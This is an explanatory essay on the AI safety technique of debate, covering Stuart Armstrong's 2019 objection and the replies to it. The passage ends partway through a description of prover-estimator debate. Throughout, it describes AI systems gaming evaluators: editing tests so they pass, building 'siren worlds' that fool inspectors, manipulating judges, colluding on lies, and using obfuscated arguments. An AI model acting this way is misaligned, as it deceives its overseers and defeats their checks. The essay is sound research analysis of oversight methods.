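# Stuart Armstrong's "Problems with AI debate" and the answers to it

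## The proposal: two AI systems argue and a human judges

Debate is a method for training AI systems. Two systems argue over a question, and a judge, either a person or a model standing in for one, rewards the system that argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. On 26 August 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published a post, "Problems with AI debate", arguing that debaters can mislead the judge and that honest arguments won't necessarily win. How far his objection applies depends on the details of the original design, especially what it requires of the judge.

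### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Training an AI system requires a signal that distinguishes good output from bad. The signal is easy to get when a computer can check the output, as with a numerical answer or code that must pass tests. Otherwise a person has to supply it, by demonstrating the task or judging the result. A person can label photographs, and the system can imitate the labels. Hardly anyone could steer the joints of a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot has done one. For some tasks, a person can neither do the task nor recognise success. An answer may then look right but contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so training on that person's approval rewards the system for answers that look right, whether or not they are.

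One remedy is to train a second system to point out flaws. But the person may be unable to assess an alleged flaw either, since the criticism can itself be flawed, and so can the reply to it. Irving and colleagues saw debate as the natural limit of this regress. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled thinking for a long time about systems that explain answers and further systems that explain the explanations, and finding the idea ridiculous. The success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, changed his mind. If each new system looks for flaws in the previous one's explanation, the process becomes a two-player game, which machine learning handles well.

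The supervision problem has become more pressing since 2018. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that carries out an entire quantitative social science project. A reader of the finished paper cannot easily tell whether the agent calculated hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reported the most surprising one. Li, Xun and colleagues add that even slight mistakes in setting up a training environment for programming often lead systems to cheat, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass. They also note that some systems that learned to cheat this way later acted dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

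### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, both debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge, who might be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), and each debater is trained to maximise its own chance of winning.

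The debaters learn by self-play, in which a single model takes both sides in many games and adjusts to the results. This keeps the two sides equally strong, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Because human time is scarce, a separate model learns to predict human verdicts and judges most of the games. After training, users can skip the debate and ask only for an opening answer, trusting that a system trained to expect a challenge will open with the answer it can best defend.

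The game differs from a school debating contest in two ways. The debaters choose their own positions, so both may defend the same answer and neither has to lie. A debater can also win by refuting one point in the opponent's case, however many points it contains, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered. This second rule lets a short debate cover a large amount of material. In the podcast, Irving gave the example of two debaters who have each written a book. If one book is 300 pages long and hides a malicious argument in the middle, the other debater need only point to that passage.

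In the 2018 paper's example, Alice and Bob debate the best place to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. To assess that answer alone, the judge would have to compare Alaska with every other destination. Bob answers Bali, so the judge now has only two places to compare, and Bali seems the better choice because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge now only has to decide whether it can. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which is the kind of fact a judge can look up.

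The debate leaves out most of what could be said about the two places, such as the quality of Bali's beaches or the pleasant Alaskan summer. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, and a debate follows a single path through it. Strong debaters choose the path, so the result is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two Go masters is evidence about their opening moves. A debater who leaves the path loses. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

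The debate ends when a debater no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's own feeling of certainty does not end it. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would have picked Bali without considering passports, and one who stopped a turn later would have picked Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. Irving and colleagues treat the resignation as the moment when the judge can judge correctly, which is true if the judge's opinion follows the facts. But if the judge would insist on Bali whatever anyone said about passports, the debate would end in the same way and the verdict could be wrong.

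### The central claim

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The reasoning is that a lie needs support, and the support has to become more and more concrete. In the podcast, Irving described a debate between people about whether quantum computers can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. A debater who misstates a definition loses as soon as the opponent points to an encyclopaedia. A debater who insists that quantum computers can solve all these problems will be asked for the algorithm and, having none, must invent one. The invented algorithm contains an error somewhere, and the opponent can trace it to a line of algebra that the judge can check.

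Irving and his coauthors do not claim to have shown that this holds in general. They write that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they expect both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's Nash equilibria, where neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that these were large assumptions and called for caution about them.

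### What the complexity analogy shows

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a program can answer the questions in the class P. If a more powerful system gives it proposed solutions to check, it can also answer the questions in NP. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to solve. NP corresponds to ordinary training on human approval, in which one AI system proposes an answer and a person accepts or rejects it.

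An opponent takes the program further. Suppose Alice makes a statement x about the question q, Bob replies with y, and the judging program H reads both and outputs 1 if Alice wins. Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some statement of hers survives every reply that Bob could make. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question (again as a fixed power), then with optimal play the same fast program can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, computer scientists believe, a great deal more, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

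Counting primes shows how a debate works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob picks out a false count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains. For a range of a million, this takes about twenty rounds. The judge checks the additions along the way and then tests whether the last number is prime.

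In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out more exactly how much effort debate saves the judge. They proved that the judge can decide any such debate by inspecting a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, or about 20 bits for a question a million bits long. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step.

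These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob must know which half of Alice's count is false, and Li and colleagues point out that finding the flaw in an argument can take far more computation than producing the argument. Later protocols try to relax that condition.

The assumption about the judge matters more for Armstrong's objection. In the 2018 model, the judge has limited powers but makes no errors. It is like a program that adds two numbers, which gets the same sum whichever debater supplied them and isn't biased toward any conclusion. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as a black-box oracle, which the debaters and judge can consult without seeing how it works. In their own model, too, the oracle's answers to the simplest sub-claims are correct by definition. The mathematics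 therefore shows how far small judgments can reach if they are reliable and skilled opponents choose which ones the judge makes, but not whether people's small judgments are reliable. Irving and colleagues themselves describe the complexity results as only analogies.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a debate, so "AI safety via debate" tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, or from four in a harder version. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them. The debaters were search procedures rather than trained models, and they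 tried out 10,000 continuations per move against the actual judge.

Irving and colleagues ran the game in two forms. In one, the liar had to name its false digit at the start. In the other, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so the liar could change its claim during the game.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar may change its story | Honest debater wins, liar must commit |
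|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player had the advantage throughout, most of all when the liar had to commit to one lie. The test with commitment was also hard on the honest player, because a separate game was played for each of the nine possible lies and the image counted as a loss for the honest player if any of them succeeded.

The lies that still succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes with random pixels were spread fairly evenly over the digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. "AI safety via debate" attributes this to the rules, which let debaters reveal only non-black pixels and so gave them no way to show that a stroke was missing. Even so, debaters searching for a win had found this judge's predictable weaknesses.

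A recent rerun of the experiment suggests that the original comparison made debate look better than it should have. The 2018 study compared debate with random pixels, whereas *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compares it with consultancy, in which one AI system makes its case with no opponent. (Consultancy experiments usually assign the adviser an answer, but here it chose its own.) When the experimenters trained the judge for the procedure in use and let it see the adviser's claim, the adviser named the right MNIST digit about 94% of the time, and the best forms of debate did no better. When they trained the judge only on random selections, a lone adviser's accuracy fell by between 3 and 23 percentage points across six sets of images as it became better at finding selections that swayed the judge, while accuracy under debate stayed roughly level. The experimenters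 conclude that the opponent mainly kept the adviser away from misleading selections. This helps when a judge has exploitable weaknesses, but it is a different benefit from the one the complexity theory predicts.

Neither version is much evidence about persuading people. Debaters who use sentences can make false, slanted or flattering claims, but a revealed pixel is always true. The network had no prior opinion about the digit, and nothing in the image could frighten or please it. The closest test of human persuasion was an informal game in which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to a human judge. If the honest player pointed to the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. According to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement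 that accompanied the paper, the honest player tended to win. However, the judge probably had little stake in what the photograph showed.

### The authors' own doubts about human judges

In a long section on reasons for worry, Irving and colleagues began with the judge. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues took the complexity result to imply that debate works as intended above some level of judging ability, but they did not know whether people reach that level. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training judges or instructing them better. A vote cancels errors that judges make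 independently, but it does little about a prejudice that most of them share.

Judges may also fail to follow the argument. The paper describes a hypothetical dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied, which the debaters reduce to one inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A careful reader can check that the inference is valid without knowing what the terms mean. The authors expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and asked whether a debater could slip in a step that only sounds logical. Much good reasoning also can't be reduced to a single step, because it weighs many pieces of weak evidence together or uses concepts that nobody has formalised. The authors were unsure that a debate that narrows to one point would assess such reasoning fairly. They thought it harmless for a debate to end in an honest admission that the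 question is too hard, but potentially disastrous for a lie to succeed.

In the 2019 interview Irving called human flaws the most important reason for concern. He also said it was difficult to decide how much the debaters should know about the judge. In the quantum computing debate, the judge misunderstood the question from the start but said so little that nobody noticed, which made the honest side's task harder. More contact with the judge would have exposed the misunderstanding, but it would also have shown a dishonest debater the judge's weaknesses. The interviewer suggested that the opponent could point out any attempt to exploit the judge's biases. Irving replied that how to balance these risks, and whether any balance works, was an open question. Soon afterwards Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a deliberately simple mathematical model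 of debate and found that even in this model a debater can have an incentive to confuse the judge, or to stall to avoid losing.

The paper also considers outright manipulation, in which a debater changes the verdict by exploiting weaknesses in the judge's reasoning instead of giving good reasons. It suggests that a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough to take control of a person's mind, so it proposes keeping statements short and relying on the opponent to expose the attempt before it succeeds. It concedes that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. Attempts to make the game gentler, for example by rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, appeared to make matters worse, because without an independent definition of honesty the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. The main remaining safeguard is the opponent's objections,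 which protect the judge only if the judge finds them more convincing than the manipulation, and Armstrong's objection starts from that condition.

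## Armstrong's case: the judge can be misled and honesty can lose

Armstrong claims that a debater can manipulate the judge and that the honest debater has no assured advantage. Either claim could be true without the other. If the opponent can always expose an attempt at manipulation, the honest debater still wins. An honest debater can also lose to an opponent who doesn't manipulate the judge, for instance because the truth takes longer to establish than the rules allow. The 2018 paper's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, has to withstand both objections.

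LessWrong's index of posts on debate, *Debate (AI safety technique)*, lists Armstrong's post as a five-minute read with three comments. Armstrong had given reasons to distrust human evaluators in earlier posts, and others later stated both of his claims more precisely.

### Outcomes that look good to whoever inspects them

In 2014, four years before anyone proposed debate, Armstrong published *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. In it, he imagines a superintelligent AI that is secretly malicious but tightly confined. Its only task is to design possible futures and show them to human inspectors, each with a plan for bringing it about. If the inspectors approve a future, the plan goes ahead. The constraints force the AI to do all this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of futures. It will therefore look for a siren world, a bad outcome optimised to look good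 to a human evaluator.

The trick might be a crude one, such as a series of coloured flashes, if any can hijack a human brain. Armstrong could imagine himself and many LessWrong readers falling for something subtler. In his example, the AI shows a future that at first looks complicated and rather frightening, but hints at something worth understanding. On closer inspection, it seems to confirm the inspector's half-formed ideas about what makes a life worthwhile, and each doubt comes to seem like further proof that the AI has understood what people value. The suffering lies at a level of complexity that no human mind will reach. Looking longer doesn't help, because the AI also designed the inspector's growing sense of insight.

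Inspectors judge a future using their values, yardsticks, habits of following up first impressions and clever schemes for finding out what is really going on, which Armstrong calls the inspection criteria. His argument depends on these criteria, however elaborate, being far simpler than a whole future universe, which leaves a lot of room for horrors they don't detect. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If a future must pass a summary test, an automated check and then a brief human inspection, a powerful search will find futures that pass all three.

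If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible futures for the one that best passes inspection can find a siren world by accident, even without a malicious AI. Armstrong took the idea from indirect normativity, an earlier proposal by Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the debate paper.

Armstrong argues that a search for approval favours "marketing worlds", which do everything possible to impress the inspector and may be terrible in other respects. This is a problem even if good futures outnumber siren worlds, as one might expect, since a siren world has to contain both the misery and the machinery for hiding it. Armstrong compares two superintelligences. One looks after independent, happy people, and the other controls puppets that can display any feeling on demand. If both know how an outside observer will score their worlds, the puppeteer is better placed to get the higher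 score, because happy people don't spend their days proving that they are happy.

In a debate, the inspection criteria are the judge's mind and the rules of the game, and training rewards each debater for satisfying them. Armstrong's remedies for siren worlds are hard to apply here because they all involve searching less. People could take the first acceptable future they find, or choose from a limited set, such as the 33 million combinations of 25 yes-or-no decisions. If some of those decisions are about which AIs to switch on, Armstrong requires that none of the AIs be optimising to pass inspection, which rules out a debater trained to win.

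However, nobody argues the other side in the 2014 story, so the inspectors' position resembles consultancy. In a debate, the opponent is as capable as the system it examines and can check details that no human would reach. Siren worlds therefore give good reason to distrust a judge's approval when a strong optimiser is pursuing it, but they don't settle whether a true objection from an equally strong opponent would change the judge's mind. The judge might already be too impressed to listen. The opponent might also have no reason to object, since it is rewarded for winning and could be more likely to win by presenting a siren world of its own.

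### Whether a bad outcome can always be explained

A true objection is useful only if someone can put it in terms the judge understands. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, posted in January, seven months before "Problems with AI debate", Armstrong (2019) asked whether that is always possible. A hellworld is a world of very low value by human standards, though it may look irresistibly good on the surface.

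The post begins with a reason to think that some hellworlds are indescribable. Only a finite number of things can be described to people, and far fewer can be described while leaving their values basically unchanged. A powerful AI could then presumably build a world whose hellish parts were too complex to describe, since nothing suggests that all indescribable worlds are good.

Armstrong then adds a second AI, one that people can trust and that always speaks in a way that increases their understanding. It might not be able to describe the world in full, but it could probably summarise what is wrong with it. Human values are vague and changeable, so calling a world bad assumes some procedure for settling what those values are, such as picking out the most stable ones or working out what people would want after further reflection. The AI could name the value that the world violates and say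 which part of the procedure produced it. Where people disagree about the procedure, the AI could list the plausible versions under which the world is bad and those under which it isn't. Because human values come from human beings, Armstrong found it almost impossible by definition that something could violate them in a way that nobody could ever summarise to a human being.

This reasoning is more favourable to debate than Armstrong's later title suggests. It implies that people could avoid hellworlds by listening to a trustworthy AI that engages in debate or plays devil's advocate. Abram Demski later used the same idea to argue for debate in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). But Armstrong was very sceptical that anyone could build a trustworthy AI, and thought that doing so would probably mean solving the whole problem of making AI friendly. The 2018 proposal is meant to draw honest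 answers from systems that nobody yet has reason to trust. Even if a good explanation of a world's badness always exists, the proposal also needs that explanation to win the debate, because a debater trained to win will not otherwise give it.

In the comments on the hellworld post, Kaj Sotala suggested that people could detect the worst worlds without a full theory of human values, by checking for immense amounts of suffering. Armstrong replied that this would be hard, or impossible, if a superintelligence had deliberately obscured the suffering. Sotala accepted the point but still thought that detecting the suffering would be easier than working out human values first. Another commenter, avturchin, suggested that some worlds might be bad although no explanation can show it, just as Gödel's theorem shows that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given system. Armstrong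 answered that this was exactly the fear behind the post.

A third exchange bears more directly on human judges. John Maxwell asked for evidence that so few descriptions leave people's values unchanged. Armstrong asked in return whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture without a change in values. Sotala thought the lecture would mainly affect instrumental values, the things people want as a means to something else. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that on many subjects people have no basic values until someone presents them with the problem. They then form values that often depend on how the question was phrased, and stick to them. His example was a well-known survey about Soviet and American journalists working in each other's countries. Americans were much readier to admit Soviet reporters if the interviewer had first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American ones.

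The same could happen in a debate about a subject the judge has never considered. Whoever frames the question first may set the standard by which the judge decides, without saying anything false. The opponent can offer a different frame but can't point to a mistake, because the judge had no earlier opinion to be talked out of. It's unclear whether this counts as manipulation. The complexity results don't cover such cases, since they assume that each question has a correct answer before the debate begins.

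Debate may be safer on narrower questions, such as whether a plan is corrigible, meaning that it leaves people able to correct an AI or its plans. William_S, another commenter, asked whether the trustworthy AI could always describe how a plan fails to be corrigible. Armstrong agreed that it could, given some definition of corrigibility. A judge would then compare the plan with a fixed definition instead of forming new values during the debate.

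### Losing although the judge reasons correctly

Siren worlds and hellworlds both involve an evaluator who can be fooled or overwhelmed. Kovařík and Carey studied a case in which nobody can lie and the judge makes no calculation errors. Their framework separates what a debate's designers can choose from what they generally have to accept. The second group, called the debate environment, includes the possible worlds and their initial probabilities. They propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, the one that does best when both sides argue well.

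Their simplest model is the feature debate. A world is a list of features, and the answer to the question is a number that depends on them. Each debater gives an answer, then they take turns revealing features, which they can select but not falsify. The judge begins with the correct probabilities, updates them on the revealed features and favours the answer closer to the resulting estimate. The judge doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal one feature and not another.

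A small example with coins shows how truth can lose. Suppose that the features are tosses of fair coins and the question is whether the first four all landed heads. The answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In fact all four landed heads, so the true answer is 1. Before the debate the judge puts the probability at 1/16. Each debater may reveal two coins. The honest debater reveals the first two, both heads. The opponent, who has answered 0, reveals the fifth and sixth coins, which have nothing to do with the question. Two relevant coins remain hidden, so the judge's estimate is now

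½ × ½ = ¼.

The false answer 0 is ¼ away from this estimate and the true answer 1 is ¾ away, so the opponent wins. This happens even though every statement in the debate was true and the judge's arithmetic was correct. An answer of ¼ would have been the most persuasive, but it is also wrong.

More turns help the honest debater only at the very end. If the question is whether all k coins landed heads, and the honest debater has revealed n heads, the judge's estimate that the answer is "yes" is 1/2^(k−n). With ten coins, showing nine heads only brings the honest debater to even odds. If one of the ten had landed tails, the debater defending "no" could have won by revealing that coin alone. Showing that every part of something is sound can take as many moves as it has parts, but showing that one part is faulty takes a single move.

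Irving's example of the two books relied on this same asymmetry, and there a debater who can't find a bad passage is likely to lose. The judge in the coin example doesn't count such a failure against the debater. A shrewder judge would notice that the opponent had used both its turns on irrelevant coins, infer that it had no tails to show, and decide for the honest side. The judge goes wrong by taking the evidence at face value, which better instructions could fix.

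That repair doesn't work for some other questions. Suppose the judge must say whether the number of heads among five coins is odd, and each debater may again reveal two coins. At least one relevant coin stays hidden, which leaves the probability at one half. The judge can't learn anything from the debaters' behaviour either, because the liar can reveal relevant coins just as the honest debater does, so the verdict is no better than a guess. A similar problem arises if the judge must say whether most of a hundred coins landed heads. If each debater reveals ten coins that favour its own side, the judge sees ten heads and ten tails whether 40 or 60 of the coins landed heads.

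The honest debater wins when the answer depends on no more features than they have turns to reveal. Once those features are revealed, the judge's estimate equals the correct answer and nothing the opponent adds can change it. If the honest debater can reveal enough that the remaining features could shift the estimate only slightly, the most persuasive answer will be close to the truth. Debate therefore suits questions that a few facts can settle and has more trouble when the answer depends on many facts together, which Irving and colleagues had also worried about.

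Real debaters can do more than the debaters in this model. They can explain how facts fit together, challenge each other and summarise many observations in one sentence. Summaries can make an honest case much shorter, but unlike a revealed coin they can be false, so the judge has to decide which summary to believe.

When Kovařík announced the paper on LessWrong, one commenter replied that every alignment method must assume some accuracy in human judgement. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects debate merely because its judges are fallible. A person who rates an AI's answers without hearing an opponent is fallible too, and the AI learns to exploit that person's weaknesses with nobody to object. But some methods can need more accuracy than others. A judge who is right about most ordinary arguments may still be wrong about the unusual ones that a debater finds by searching for a way to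 win. The reply also doesn't address the feature debates, where the judge calculates perfectly and the honest side runs out of turns.

### Persuading the judge to disregard the question

In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* (2021), Joe Collman attacked the assumption, retained in the feature debate, that the judge decides according to the rules. Human judges receive instructions but still have to decide whether to follow them. Collman argued that capable debaters will persuade the judge to ignore the instructions.

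Suppose the question is which of two bridge designs is cheaper. One debater gives the correct answer and supports it well. The other says almost nothing about bridges. Instead, it describes a way to stop an epidemic that is about to begin, and adds that future systems will volunteer such information only if judges reward it. A judge who cares about the consequences of the verdict has a reason to let the second debater win. If judges often respond this way, training will teach both debaters to look for whatever the judge would most like to reward, and the original question will matter less and less.

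This differs from ordinary manipulation because the information about the epidemic may be true, and the judge may be right to value it above the price of a bridge. But the debate has still failed to show which bridge is cheaper. The debater could also use a threat, a flattering story or a false promise. The honest debater can remind the judge of the instructions, but the reminder has to be more persuasive than the offer. Since the honest debater is also playing to win, it may do better by making a larger offer of its own.

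A stricter rule could take away the judge's discretion, for example by requiring the judge to count every unanswered statement as true and every refuted statement as false, unless someone refutes the refutation. But that rule rewards whoever gets the last word. To prevent this, the judge needs the freedom to dismiss a bad reply, and that freedom lets the debaters manipulate the judge again. Designers could instead discard verdicts from judges who plainly strayed from the question. This would deal with the epidemic case, but probably not with an appeal that looks like an ordinary answer.

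Collman's conclusion is about optimal play, so it applies most clearly to debaters that are extremely good at finding appeals that sway a judge. Weaker debaters might never find those appeals and might simply answer the question. Debate could therefore work well in early trials and become less reliable as the debaters improved. Irving and colleagues hoped that stronger play would instead bring the verdict closer to the truth.

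## How defenders of debate answer

Defenders of debate have mostly addressed Armstrong's objection in their own work, without replying to his post. Some rely on the opponent to expose manipulation, some change the rules so that dishonest play no longer gives an advantage, and some make weaker claims for the method.

### Relying on the opponent

The 2018 paper already counted on the opponent's objections to protect the judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published in February 2019, six months before Armstrong's post, Irving and Askell explained when they expected this to work. Debaters may argue about anything, including the judge's biases, so a biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater points out the bias can still reach an unbiased verdict. But a judge who likes hearing a prejudice confirmed will reward debaters for playing to it, and the debates will end up more biased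 than the judge was. Irving and Askell therefore expected debate to amplify the judge's good and bad qualities alike. They called this only an intuition, and did not know whether people are good enough judges to benefit.

They proposed to find out by experiment, with people as both the debaters and the judge. One idea builds on a study in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs. Employers' response rates differed depending on whether the name on an otherwise identical CV sounded white or African American. In the debate version, two debaters would argue over whether to call the applicant back. An objection based on the name might look plainly racist once a debater had to state it, and some judges might then reject it. The experimenters wouldn't need to know who deserved the job, since the answer shouldn't depend on the name.

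Such experiments have to test the best dishonest strategy, which is difficult. If the debaters are beginners, the honest one may win only because the other hasn't learned to lie well. Experimenters can let debaters practise and keep the most successful ones, but Irving and Askell accepted that a better lie might still exist. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", much as earlier research had identified amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals.

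Defenders who give this reply accept that a debater can manipulate some judges. They dispute only that good judges remain easy to manipulate when a capable opponent is warning them, and in 2019 nobody had the evidence to settle that. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, still lists open problems inspired by Irving and Askell's paper. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed studies that seemed to show people successfully supervising stronger AI systems. They found that the people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

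### If every bad argument has an answer

Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (December 2020) comes closest to a direct reply, though it starts from Armstrong's posts on siren worlds and hellworlds rather than from "Problems with AI debate". If someone can always explain why a bad proposal is bad, as the hellworld post suggests, people need a system that finds these explanations, which Demski calls defeaters. But a system trained only to object will learn to produce convincing objections to good proposals too. Demski therefore also assumes that every bad objection has a defeater, as does every bad reply to an objection.

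In the comments, Demski described a kind of judge that debate might help. The judge has to check the length of a travelling salesman's route, but approves any route that the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without looking at the distances. This judge is easy to manipulate, but debate still works if the judge goes back to the distances once the other debater explains the trick. The judge can therefore be gullible, as long as explanations correct the mistakes.

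Demski also proposed scoring each turn separately. A debater gains 1 point for convincingly defeating the previous statement, and loses 2 if the opponent then convincingly defeats the reply. If the probability of that is p, a reply is worth on average

1 − 2p,

so it pays only when p is below one half. A debater who expects the opponent to expose a lie does better to concede.

The same sum can also discourage honesty. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that if every argument, even a true one, has some objection that would convince the judge, nothing in the game separates honest from dishonest play. The first debater can open with a lie, and the second will concede because it expects another lie to defeat any true objection. Shah concluded that some honest arguments must have no false reply that would convince the judge. Demski acknowledged that the case for the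 scoring rule was weak, but preferred a milder assumption, that convincing lies may always exist but are harder to find during training than honest answers.

Even if a true explanation always exists, false ones may be common and easy to find. Demski's argument shows how debate could cope with a fallible judge, but only by assuming something close to the 2018 paper's central claim, which Armstrong disputes. The milder assumption may also become less safe as debaters get better at searching.

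### Rules against evasion and shifting definitions

A team at OpenAI led by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano was already testing debates between people when Armstrong's post appeared. They were looking for ways dishonest debaters could win, though their work wasn't a reply to the post. They used short physics puzzles that experts could solve and judges found confusing. One puzzle asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small improvement over unaided judges would not have shown.

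Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand questions, or asked new ones to change the subject. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then filled in the parts with true statements, which put the honest debater on the defensive. Armstrong's example of the survey about Soviet journalists depended on a similar power to frame the question first. Barnes and Christiano recount in *Debate update* (2020) that the team introduced a new rule for each trick.

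| What the dishonest debater did | The rule that countered it |
|---|---|
| Avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points | Debaters list claims and objections, and the next round deals with only one of them |
| Made true claims that together gave a false impression | Debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
| Changed the meaning of a term during the debate | Cross-examination |
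| Kept returning to the same question | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next topic |
| Claimed to be 99.99% sure when 98% was right | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

Cross-examination deals with a trick that came up in a puzzle about an iceberg containing trapped air. A dishonest debater can use "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air together in one step of an argument, and the ice alone in another. Each step is true under one of these meanings, but neither meaning makes every step true. Whichever step the opponent attacks, the debater can claim to have used the meaning that makes it true. The opponent can explain the switch, but judges found the long explanation hard to follow.

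Under the new rule, the system saves a copy of a debater each time that debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent has since attacked, so it can't tailor its answer to defend that step. If it always defines a term the same way, the opponent can attack the step that is false under that definition, and if its definitions vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The experiments used people, who can't be copied, so a debater who got an unexpected answer could instead return to the point where the term first came up and continue the debate from there. In the mathematical model, where debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check.

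These rules weaken Armstrong's first claim because they remove several ways of misleading a judge, without requiring the judge to see through them alone. The judge must still decide the narrow question at the end. Online workers hired as judges were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team switched to people who had answered all five questions of a critical reasoning test correctly. Even if such judges do well on physics puzzles, they may be easier to sway on subjects that frighten or flatter them.

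### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In December 2020 the team reported that they could not stop debaters from using obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. An honest debater can use a quick test to show that the number has smaller factors, without finding any. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there are no factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which without being able to factor the number.

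A judge might see through that example, because the honest debater can explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. Barnes and Christiano also gave a more general method. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks some claim A that seems about 50% likely, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each assertion again in the same way, and there is still exactly one error. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 final steps, and an opponent who has to guess which branch to attack reaches the false step about once in a thousand debates.

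The trick works only if a few errors are enough to ruin the argument, the argument is too long to search, and neither debater knows where the errors are. The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that a flaw, if there were one, would be easy to find. An expert may be confident that an argument is sound because they have solved hundreds of similar problems, and a layperson can't check that. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying.

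Rejecting all long arguments would not help, because honest ones can be just as long. In both cases one debater vouches for a complicated argument, and the other insists that it contains an error but can't say where. The steps the judge checks are always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. The honest side can therefore lose even when nobody exploits a weakness in the judge's reasoning. This strongly supports Armstrong's second claim, and it came from people trying to make debate work. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may have to trust only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive many errors.

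### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, turned this conclusion into a new protocol. They wrote it to solve the obfuscation problem and not to answer Armstrong. The debaters now have different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
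2. Alice states whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
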